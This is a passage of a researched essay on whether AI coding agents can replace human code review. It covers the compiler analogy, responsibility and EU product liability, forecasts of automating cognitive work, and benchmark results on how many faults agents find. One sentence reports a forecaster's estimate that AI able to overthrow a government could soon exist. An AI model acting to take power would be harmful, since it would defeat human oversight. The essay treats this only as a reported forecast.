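Her remedies also require far less than a return to manual work. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on simulators. A software company could likewise have its engineers diagnose some real faults without agents and practise handling failures on a copy of the system. This would take some time, but nobody would have to read 30,000 changes a day.

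### Programmers stopped reading compiler output

People who think code can go unread have a more ambitious reply to Bainbridge, which is that programmers have already lost a similar skill with little harm. O'Reilly's *The Quality of Auto-Generated Code* observes that 40 years ago programmers might have cared about the assembly language a compiler produced, which is a readable form of the processor's instructions. Today hardly anyone looks at it, except some people who write device drivers or software for embedded systems. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* predicts that ordinary code will likewise become a throwaway by-product.

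The comparison with compilers shows that people do not have to read everything a machine produces. Whether the same is true of coding agents depends on why programmers trust compilers, and writers on the subject give several reasons.

The usual reason is that language models are less predictable than compilers. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) argues that compilers faithfully translate a program, while a language model is likely to produce different code from the same prompt run twice. Even at the least random output setting, an update to the model changes its behaviour. Osmani's *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) agrees that nobody can certify a model the way they certified older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice.

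An agent's unpredictability matters less than it first appears. An agent that left out the third login service every time would be predictable but still wrong. A compiler could pick different instructions on each run and be right every time, provided they all did what the program specified. Companies also normally keep the code an agent wrote instead of regenerating it, and that code is as predictable as any other.

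The larger difference is in what the machine has to translate. The designers of a programming language define what each statement means. If a line multiplies a price by a quantity, the compiler may use any instructions that compute that product. If the result differs, the compiler has a bug, and in principle anyone can prove it by comparing the output with the definition. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, has a machine-checked proof, based on such a definition, that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning.

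The instruction "Let customers sign in with GitHub" has no such definition. Thousands of different programs would satisfy it, including one that removes another sign-in option to make room. The agent has to choose among them by guessing what the company wants. A compiler never has to guess whether customers would miss the old button, because the programmer has already decided whether to keep it.

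People trust compilers even though they are imperfect. In *The Future of Compiler Correctness*, an older post, the computer scientist John Regehr says that correct compilers do not exist, and that what matters is having a good idea of when a compiler is wrong. Teams that build large embedded systems often switch off a compiler's optimisations for a few modules, or write code that avoids its known bugs. This is encouraging for agents, since it suggests that people can rely on a faulty tool if they know where its faults are.

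But they acquire that knowledge through use, and Randall points out that millions of people use the same parts of a compiler. A change an agent writes for one company runs only in that company's product, so nobody else will find its bugs. Users can still learn which kinds of mistakes a model tends to make, but companies replace their models every few months, and part of that knowledge goes out of date each time.

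*Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* accepts that today's methods are not enough, and expects the strongest version of the prediction to depend on formal methods, in which people state mathematically what a program must do and software proves that the code does it. A formal specification would give the agent's task a fixed meaning, like that of a C program, which would make the comparison with compilers a good one.

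People would still need to get the specification right, just as StrongDM's group has to get its scenarios right. The specification "A customer with a valid GitHub account can sign in" would permit the faulty change, and a proof can't cover a requirement that everyone forgot.

The history of compilers also partly answers Bainbridge. Programmers who stopped reading assembly still designed, wrote and debugged programs in C or Java, so they kept practising most of the skills they needed. Ronacher likewise says in *The Final Bottleneck* that higher-level languages let people write faster without taking away the core skill of engineering. An engineer who hands both writing and debugging to agents gets much less of that practice. Writing specifications and scenarios may be an adequate substitute, but no generation of engineers has yet learned the job that way.

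Few critics want people to read all the code. threedots.tech often leaves the code for the part of an application that users see unread, as long as that part looks right and works. The programmer Dave Thomas says in *AI Changes Nothing* that agents think well locally but lose sight of the big picture. He wants programmers to act as editors who direct and cut, and is content for agents to do most of the typing.

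### Ronacher's argument from responsibility

Ronacher's argument is about responsibility, so it would hold even if agents explained code perfectly and engineers never lost a skill. He expects machines to review the code they write, so whatever reaches a person will already have passed the most capable review available, and the person can add little except a signature. But he holds that non-sentient machines can never carry responsibility, and that society will insist that somebody does. If the person who signs is responsible, he concludes, that person must be able to understand what the machine produced.

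He therefore thinks teams may have to accept the slow pace of human review as a limit. When work arrives faster than people can handle it, he says, a team must restrict how much comes in or the queue will grow without end. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting when he wrote. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. Monperrus would let agents clear the queue instead.

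The weakest part of the argument is the step from being responsible for code to having to understand it, and Ronacher himself gives the best objection. Before the industrial revolution, a weaver answered for a bad piece of cloth, but afterwards the factory did, and it simply replaced the cloth. Factory owners could be responsible for what they sold without inspecting every thread. Ronacher suspects that software is different, but he concedes that responsibility might move upwards in a similar way and says it is not yet clear how.

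In response, several engineers propose making a person responsible for the result without requiring that person to read the code. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, says that every change needs a person who owns the decision to ship it, and that this person can decide how closely to look. The Claude Code team's version of the rule, which appears as a heading in Wang's account, is "You land it, you own it".

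The security standards that corporate customers rely on are mostly compatible with AI-written code. Randall examined two widely used ones, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects its systems and data. Under both, auditors check whether the company authorises, tests and approves its changes, and whether the approver is someone other than the author, but not who typed the code. A company would fail an audit if its agents merged changes under a shared account with no named person answerable for them, and it would also fail if a human author did the same.

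Many teams already approve some code changes without reading them. They use Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to outside components, and let its changes merge automatically when the tests pass. Randall argues that the person or team that once chose, in a settings file, to allow these merges is still responsible for that decision. In some fields, one such decision would probably not be enough. As Randall understands them, the standards for aircraft software, medical devices and cars require a company to trace each requirement through the code to a test, with named engineers responsible along the way.

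It is fair to hold people responsible for outcomes only if they can affect them. An engineer who must approve 200 changes a week takes the blame for a fault but has no time to prevent it, and Randall notes that such an engineer gains nothing when the changes are sound. The managers who set that number and decide how much testing to pay for have far more influence over the result. If companies want to stop requiring engineers to read code, they should also stop holding engineers responsible for it just because they signed off on it.

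Even then, the comparison with cloth has limits, because a factory can replace a bad roll, but some software failures, such as a leak of a customer's medical history, can't be undone. People who answer for a failure also have to explain it and prevent the next one. If nobody understands the fault, the company can still pay compensation, but it can't credibly promise that the fault won't return.

### Who is liable under current law

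Legal responsibility for code already largely does not depend on having read it. An agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so claims go to the people and companies around it. Stanford Law School finds that US product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties were not developed with a view to software that no human had reviewed. A customer who sues for negligence would have to show that the seller took too little care, and courts have not settled whether letting agents do all the review counts as too little.

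The European Union has clearer rules for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Whether an engineer read every line of the code therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the company is liable.

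The directive also makes some of these cases easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. A company may defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company could not defend itself by saying that its own staff had never looked at the code. The company also cannot exclude this liability by contract.

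The directive protects only individuals, however, and only against certain losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A family may have a claim if a faulty update destroys its photographs, but a retailer that can't take orders for a day because of the same update must rely instead on its contract and on national law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for it.

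Most customers of a product like StrongDM's are businesses, so their contracts matter most. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller could replace the usual disclaimer with a warranty tied to its test results, such as a minimum satisfaction score. It knows of no seller that has done so. Investors would see a new warranty as voluntarily taking on liability, and insurers have no category for software that agents wrote and tested without human review.

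The seller can't easily pass the cost to the company that supplied the model either. According to Randall, several large providers will defend customers against claims that generated code infringes intellectual property, within conditions and limits, but none will cover losses caused by errors in the code. Randall says this is because a provider can estimate how many infringement claims it will face and cap what it pays, but the cost of a defect depends on the customer's business. The same coding error might hide a button on one company's website and expose another company's payroll.

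This leaves most of the risk with the company that sells the software. If its agents leave a former employee's access open and the employee steals data, the company may face claims larger than its income from the product.

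## The case that agents able to oversee code could do most cognitive work

The claim that agents able to oversee code could do most other cognitive work has some intuitive appeal, because checking a piece of work often takes more understanding than following instructions to produce it. The claim is only about ability. A company that lets agents oversee its code still has to decide who is responsible for the result, and it would face the same decision in accounting, insurance or any other office work it handed over.

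### The argument in steps

The argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Overseeing code takes four abilities: grasping what somebody wants from a vague request, judging whether a plan is sound, detecting errors that look plausible, and knowing when to ask a person.
2. People who supervise other computer-based work use the same four abilities.
3. An agent that has these abilities when it oversees code also has them when it oversees other work.
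4. Agents can do the work that those people supervise, so supervision is the last human step.
5. Therefore, agents able to oversee code could remove the last human step in most other cognitive work too.

The second premise is easy to accept. Suppose an agent at an insurance company drafts a decision on a flood claim. Its human supervisor has to know what the company means by a fair settlement and decide whether the case needs an assessor's visit. The supervisor should also notice if the repair estimate includes a room that never flooded, and phone the policyholder if the dates don't match. An engineer reviewing the sign-in change does much the same things with code.

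The third premise is harder to defend, because the different material may matter a great deal. A copy editor and a structural engineer both detect plausible errors, but neither could do the other's job. A language model has an advantage over them because its training covers both fields. Only tests outside software can show how far the ability carries over, and even high scores may not settle the question. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that models matched industry experts on a broad test of job tasks while AI's economic effects stayed muted.

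Daniel Miessler's *Exactly Why and How AI Will Replace Knowledge Work* (2026) defends a broad version of the fourth premise without relying on code review. Miessler, a security specialist who has worked in and advised companies for more than 25 years, argues that agents have to beat a low standard. In most companies, he says, instructions are out of date or missing, and two people given the same process produce very different work. He thinks human expertise seems out of AI's reach mainly because nobody has written it down. His example is Cliff, whom everyone calls when a server fails but who has never documented what he knows. If someone recorded Cliff's knowledge in files that agents can read, all of them could use it at once, and it would still be available after he retired.

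Naur's compiler is a problem for this view, because Group B had thorough documents and still proposed changes that would have ruined the design. Miessler grants that experts know things they cannot explain. He expects the gap to keep closing as companies write more down and AI tools get better at drawing knowledge out of people, but he doesn't measure how much of an expert's judgment these methods capture. He also leaves people to decide what to build, because he thinks AI has no desires of its own. Setting goals is part of oversight, so even Miessler would not automate all of it.

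Some programmers already spend almost all their time on supervision. In Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a software consultant describes Grimm, a hedge fund's internal tool that runs from two to more than a hundred copies of Claude. The consultant no longer writes code but tells a manager agent in plain English what to do, such as sending the day's work on one subsystem to the employee who knows it best. The consultant expects the same change to reach knowledge work in general. The post discloses that the fund has a large stake in Anthropic. The post supports the idea that people are left with supervision when agents write the code, but a person still supervises the agents, and the claim about other knowledge work is a prediction.

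### What full automation of software would require

The start-up Mechanize makes a more careful argument about how software relates to other work. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that AI models that beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks still needed constant supervision because of how they were trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A program can grade the attempts if the task is to make a thorough set of tests pass.

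It is much harder to grade whether an agent understood a customer who had no full specification in mind, or whether its code will be easy to maintain. It is also hard to grade whether the agent avoided what the essay calls "trapdoor decisions", presumably choices that are easy to make and hard to reverse. Choosing how to store customers' identities might be one, if every later sign-in service has to fit it. These judgments are roughly what oversight requires beyond finding a wrong condition in a line of code.

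Erdil and colleagues expect richer and more varied training tasks to produce more general ability, much as training on huge amounts of text did for language. This would support the extension argument, because an agent that learned to handle vague requests in software might also handle them in other fields. Mechanize builds such training environments commercially, so it has a financial interest in this view. Alternatively, each field may need its own tasks and graders, in which case success in software would leave most of the work of automating other fields still to do.

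The essay predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code, but that most engineering jobs would not disappear at once. Engineers would move to work that is harder to automate, such as defining what an application should do, planning features, testing, and coordinating between teams. This has since partly happened on Anthropic's Claude Code team, although Claude also writes the tests there.

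Full automation is a far more demanding goal, which Erdil and colleagues define as the point at which technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. They think it would take AI able to handle nearly every responsibility a person could carry out at a computer, which they call a "drop-in remote worker". They therefore expect full automation to come surprisingly late, probably after AI has taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs. Software engineering could be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" of those jobs to go, because coding is the only part of the profession that is easy to automate.

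This means that fully automating software engineering requires general ability, but not that every agent able to review code competently has it. A hospital with no human doctors would need machines that could do everything doctors do, but a machine that reads X-rays reliably enough to work unchecked could still be useless at everything else in the hospital.

According to the essay, if agents have fully automated software engineering, they can do nearly all computer-based work. Full automation includes competent code review, but agents could review code well for years while people still decided what to build. The essay's argument therefore doesn't establish whether agents that can review code competently can also do nearly all computer-based work.

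The essay does support the extension claim for agents that take over all of oversight, including setting goals and judging what customers will want. This is partly true by definition, because if software engineering includes whatever an engineer might have to do at a computer, an agent that does all of it is effectively a general office worker. This version of the claim also gives little warning of wider automation. If Erdil and colleagues are right about the order of events, agents will already have taken over many other office jobs by the time they oversee software entirely alone.

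### When agents review 95% of changes

Most companies that adopt agent review will spend some time between these extremes, with agents reviewing most changes and people reviewing the rest. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week and agents review 950 of them alone. These are repairs with a clear bug report, updates to outside components, and small additions that existing tests cover, and each would take a human reviewer about six minutes. People review the other 50, which include the request for GitHub sign-in, a new way of charging customers, and a plan to move the customer database. Each of these takes a person about three hours, mostly spent finding out what colleagues want and what could go wrong.

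The agents have taken over 95% of the changes but only 39% of the review time, or 95 of the 245 hours that people would have spent. Every further thousand changes would bring another 50 difficult ones, so with the same 245 hours people could now deal with at most 1.6 times as many changes as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A forum comment in the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies it to AI research and concludes that progress can speed up at most a hundredfold if the activities that AI barely helps with make up 1% of the work. The comment adds that great skill at other activities can soften the limit, for example when a better choice of experiments lets a team run fewer of them.

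The hours don't show which abilities the agents have demonstrated. Reviewing the 950 changes is good evidence that they can detect errors, but little evidence of whether they can interpret a vague request or judge a plan. The bug report already described the goal, and most of the changes were too small to need a plan.

Whether the agents have shown that they know when to ask depends on how the 50 were chosen. If engineers wrote a rule that changes to billing always go to a person, as the Claude Code team did, the agents haven't shown that ability either. If the agents chose which changes to pass on, they have shown some of that ability, but their overall score can be misleading. Suppose they pass on 45 of the 50 difficult changes and approve the other five themselves. They have sorted 99.5% of all changes correctly but missed a tenth of the ones that needed human judgment, possibly including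 the sign-in change that drops a button.

In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) reports no longer reading code at all. Agents write the code and gather evidence that it works, another model checks the evidence, and Bronsdon questions that model about exceptions and anything that calls for judgment. Bronsdon excludes truly critical or life-threatening systems, where people should presumably still read the code. This is a plausible description of a productive week, but it doesn't show how much of the result depends on the few decisions Bronsdon still makes.

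A defender of the extension claim could reply that the difficult share will shrink. If people hand over the new charging system to agents next year and the database the year after, and the results hold up, each step is evidence that agents can judge plans and interpret goals. This reasoning is fair if the share shrinks because the agents have improved, but it could also shrink because the company relaxed its rules or stopped attempting difficult changes.

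The example also suggests that agents may be able to do a great deal of other work without general ability. Some office jobs contain few cases like the 50. An insurer's routine claims might resemble the 950, with a clear request and a known procedure, and agents with modest judgment might handle nearly all of them. "Most cognitive work" could mean most tasks or most entire jobs. Agents could do most tasks long before they could do most entire jobs, because a job still needs a person as long as one important task in it does.

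### Cotra's milestones

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a way to measure automation without counting tasks. Cotra asks what would happen to a sector's output if its people suddenly stopped working, and what would happen if its machines did. In farming, as in every major sector so far, output would be zero without people. Tractors make farmers far more productive, but they don't plough fields by themselves.

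She defines three thresholds. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase productivity, as in chess, where adding a human partner to a computer now uses more resources without improving its play.

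To apply this to software, suppose a company's people and agents together produce 1,000 acceptable changes a week. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Changes a week without people | Changes a week without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 700 |
| Adequacy | 20 | 600 |
| Parity | 400 | 350 |
| Supremacy | 1,100 | 100 |

The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and agents make each other more productive. At parity, this company would lose 650 changes a week without its agents and 600 without its people. Its agents would contribute more than its staff, but it would still lose over half its output if the staff left. Cotra earlier defined the "full automation" of AI research and development as a slowdown of less than 25% when the technical staff leave. Here, that would mean the company still made more than 750 changes a week without people. She calls that threshold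 arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity.

Monperrus thinks human reviewers now cost more than their routine code reviews are worth, which amounts to claiming AI supremacy in that one task. To replace humans in all of oversight, agents would need something close to supremacy across the whole job. StrongDM's three-person team hasn't tested this, because its members still write the specifications and correct the system.

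Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, giving six milestones. AI production covers everything needed to build and run AI systems, including chip factories and power plants, so it depends on robots and physical skills outside the extension claim. Her research milestones are more relevant to that claim. In April 2026 Cotra thought that agents had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, and that a laboratory staffed only by agents would come to a halt within weeks. But she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that they had reached it, and she pointed out that the change would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could only just manage it.

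She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that supremacy in AI research would follow within another year. Together, these rough intervals put supremacy at about 2031.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, also treat automated coding and automated office work as separate events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would choose to keep for coding over its human software engineers. This is close to Cotra's parity, applied to coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for it was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland was very uncertain, giving a one in ten chance that it would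 arrive after October 2070.

Three months later the group moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence came from METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

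The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli objects to moving from a forecast of automated AI research to a forecast of general automation. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's estimate concerns only the first, and that people who expect general automation to take much longer usually dispute the step to the second. They think progress in other fields will depend on outside constraints, such as data collection. Tadepalli finds it plausible that loosely defined tasks will hold AI back. The claim that agents able to oversee code could do most cognitive work requires a similar step, from success in one unusually measurable field to success in most others.

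In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind, especially its solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He concedes that AI has advanced fastest in the parts of mathematics where answers are easy to check, but argues that AI research is also easy to check because laboratories can measure whether a new method trains a better model.

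In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He says current models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit his videos. His forecast depends on AI researchers building more general successors, making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Someone can therefore share Patel's short timeline and still deny that skill at overseeing code is enough for general ability.

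Erdil, a co-author of the Mechanize essay who now works at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of AI surpassing any human expert before 2029 at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers alone, working with a fixed supply of computing power and data, could speed up progress enough. Patel's summary does not define full automation. If it includes physical work, Erdil could expect office work to be automated well before 2040.

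People with the shortest timelines think there may be very little warning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. By contrast, the more than 1,500 employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) expect 89 million more jobs by 2032. Their expectations reflect how companies plan to hire and provide little evidence about what AI will be able to do.

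Recent experience is a reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that progress was faster than most forecasters had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if extended to between six and 18 months.

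But forecasters who agree on how fast test scores will rise can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. Mechanize expects a longer wait because it considers test scores a weaker guide to general ability than Lifland does, so another year of rising scores could leave both views unchanged.

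## How well agents find faults in code

Whether agents can take over human oversight of code depends first on whether they can find the faults in a change. Researchers measure this with recall, the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of reported faults that are real.

Suppose 100 changes contain 20 faults, with at most one in each change. An agent reports a problem in 25 of the changes, and 15 of its reports are right. Its recall, the share of the faults it found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. An agent can easily raise either number if it lets the other fall. If it reported a problem in every change, it could reach 100% recall with only 20% precision. If it reported only the most obvious fault, it would have 100% precision and 5% recall.

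An agent that helps a human reviewer needs high precision, because the reviewer has to check each report. If it replaces the reviewer, it also needs high recall, because the company merges any faults it misses. In the example, the company would merge the 75 changes that the agent did not report, including five faulty ones.

Engineers can estimate an agent's precision by checking the faults it reports. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real code change. Researchers therefore test agents on faults they planted or faults that were found later, but neither method covers faults that nobody has discovered.

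### What human reviewers catch

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and even fewer to one serious enough to block a change. At least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain. Programmers judged a third of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about two thirds by the reviewer's third review of it. The share of useful comments also fell when a change touched 20 or more files.

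These figures match what Bacchelli and Bird found two years earlier. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply to the Microsoft paper, correctly objects that the figures don't measure recall, the share of defects that reviewers catch. If 15 of 100 review comments concern defects, the reviewers may have caught 15 defects out of 16 or 15 out of 150.

Fagan's formal inspections caught 82% of the errors at Aetna, but the lighter reviews that replaced them probably catch a smaller share. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs from the histories of popular open-source projects. They found about as many bugs that reviewers had caught before merging as bugs that came to light afterwards, which at face value puts human recall at about 50%. But the ratio depends partly on how the researchers sampled and filtered the bugs, and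 it leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

### CriticGPT and its successor

OpenAI found early evidence that a model could catch more planted bugs than paid reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique such code, rewarding critiques that contractors would rate highly.

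CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to their unfamiliarity with particular libraries. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

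The experiment used short answers to programming questions, and contractors rather than colleagues who knew a codebase. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's next reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They write that CriticGPT's design suited simpler tasks and could not have gone into everyday use. The new reviewer could search the whole codebase and run the code, so it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

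OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because engineers stop using a tool that interrupts them for nothing. By its reasoning, a comment is worth making only if:

*P*(correct) × saving > cost of checking + *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right, takes $20 of an engineer's time to check, and does another $30 of damage if it is wrong. Its expected cost is $32, so it must save more than about $53 when it is right to be worthwhile. A report of a broken login page would easily save that much, unlike a report of a spelling mistake.

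This rule is sensible for an assistant but less suitable for an agent that approves changes alone, because no person would then look for the faults the agent was not sure enough to mention. An agent's score as an assistant may therefore understate what the same model could find with different instructions.

### Scores on real faults

Yang and colleagues turned their collection of bugs into a benchmark called CRBugBench. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases. In each task, the agent receives a snapshot of the codebase and the change that introduced the bug, along with the change's title and description. Nobody tells the agent that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any finding describes the known bug.

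The best agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, put the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had found 47.7%, so the score rose by 24 percentage points in five months.

People and the agent together would have found 82.1% of the bugs. The researchers built the benchmark so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points to the reviewers' 50. That is about 320 bugs that people had missed. The agent also missed about 100 bugs that people had caught, which is a reason to keep human reviewers, though that number would be much smaller if the agent continued to improve at the same pace.

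The total also holds only if people who see an agent's report still find everything they would have found without it, and they may not. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received a model's review reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

Scores were as much as 25.5% lower on the private code than on the open-source projects. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files, or running the program. This difference explained about a fifth of the gap. Some of the open-source projects may also have been in the models' training data, which can't have included the private code. Most companies' code is private, so the lower scores are probably the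 better guide for them.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower number and concludes that agents should not decide what gets merged. Its best systems found only about a third of 174 known defects in open-source Python projects. But it tested older models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2, and all its defects had already got past human reviewers. One of its two best systems used GPT-5 mini and found 33.7%. An agent using the same model found 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that reviewers had missed. The two benchmarks used different software around the model, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that their results differ much less than the headline numbers do. Claude Opus 5 found nearly twice as many of those CRBugBench bugs as the GPT-5 mini agent.

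### Which faults agents miss

How well agents find faults depends heavily on the type of fault. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a separate team at the University of Illinois, built a benchmark called SecPRBench from 265 real security flaws in nine widely used programs. These include the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Each agent reviews the change that introduced a flaw, or in a few cases a repair that failed to remove one. It gets credit only if it explains the cause of the flaw, even if it points at the right line.

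Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. The four best models were too close together for the researchers to separate them statistically, but all four did worse on some kinds of flaw than on others:

| Type of flaw | Number | Grok 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 125 | 84% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Integer overflow | 44 | 84% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
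| Logic error | 86 | 70% | 67% | 63% | 62% |
| Concurrency | 10 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't access. An integer overflow occurs when a number grows too large for the space the program reserved for it, and a concurrency flaw occurs when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Ten cases are too few to say much about these three kinds of flaw. Logic errors, which are mistakes in the steps a program follows, such as a check in the wrong place, made up 13 of the 23 flaws that none of the eight models found.

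This pattern makes sense because a reviewer can recognise many memory errors from general rules about how programs use memory, but often has to know what a particular program is supposed to do to recognise a logic error. Agents have still improved quickly. Under the same conditions, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Logic errors were among the types of flaw where it improved most.

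CRBugBench covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The researchers estimated how each feature of a bug affected the odds that agents would find it, holding the other features constant. Visibility in the changed lines had the largest effect, multiplying the odds by 2.6. High severity nearly doubled them. Bugs that made a program awkward to use had less than half the odds of being found that bugs causing malfunctions had. Large changes were harder to review. So were bug fixes, perhaps because the agents concentrated on whether the fix worked. Human reviewers did better than agents on maintainability but worse on severe bugs and reliability.

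Agents usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. Across six leading models in CRBugBench, 95.6% of reviews opened the faulty file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. In 68% of the misses in SecPRBench, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. In one case, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, caused it to use memory it had already released. All eight agents reported a problem in that file, but four said that the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake.

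A report that identifies the right section of code but misdiagnoses the fault can still help a human reviewer, who may find the real flaw while checking it. The report is much less useful when another agent does the repair, because that agent may act on the wrong diagnosis and leave the real flaw in place.

Agents can also rely too much on written claims about what code does. A change to Selenium, a program for testing websites, didn't do what its description and a comment in the code said it was meant to do, but every model approved it. Running code accounted for only about 8% of the agents' steps, so they rarely tested such claims. If the description of the sign-in change said that all existing services still worked, a reviewing agent might make the same mistake.

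Both general benchmarks probably leave out many faults like the dropped sign-in button. Pereira and colleagues discarded defects that a reviewer could not infer from the code, and CRBugBench's filters favour bugs that somebody described clearly. High recall on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that agents notice when code runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

### The price of finding more

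An agent can often raise its recall by reporting more. Anthropic publishes a set of instructions and tools for security review called the Defending Code reference harness. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.5% of the SecPRBench flaws it reviewed, including all ten concurrency flaws, compared with 73.8% without it. It also reported 8.4 findings per change, up from 2.5, at about ten times the cost. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because the agent more often reported nothing.

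Without the Defending Code harness, all eight models missed six of the flaws that it found. Each of the six reports that caught these flaws contained between 14 and 32 findings, so an engineer would have had to read through a long list to reach the one that mattered. Neither SecPRBench nor CRBugBench measures how many of the other findings were false alarms, and some may have been real faults that nobody has reported yet.

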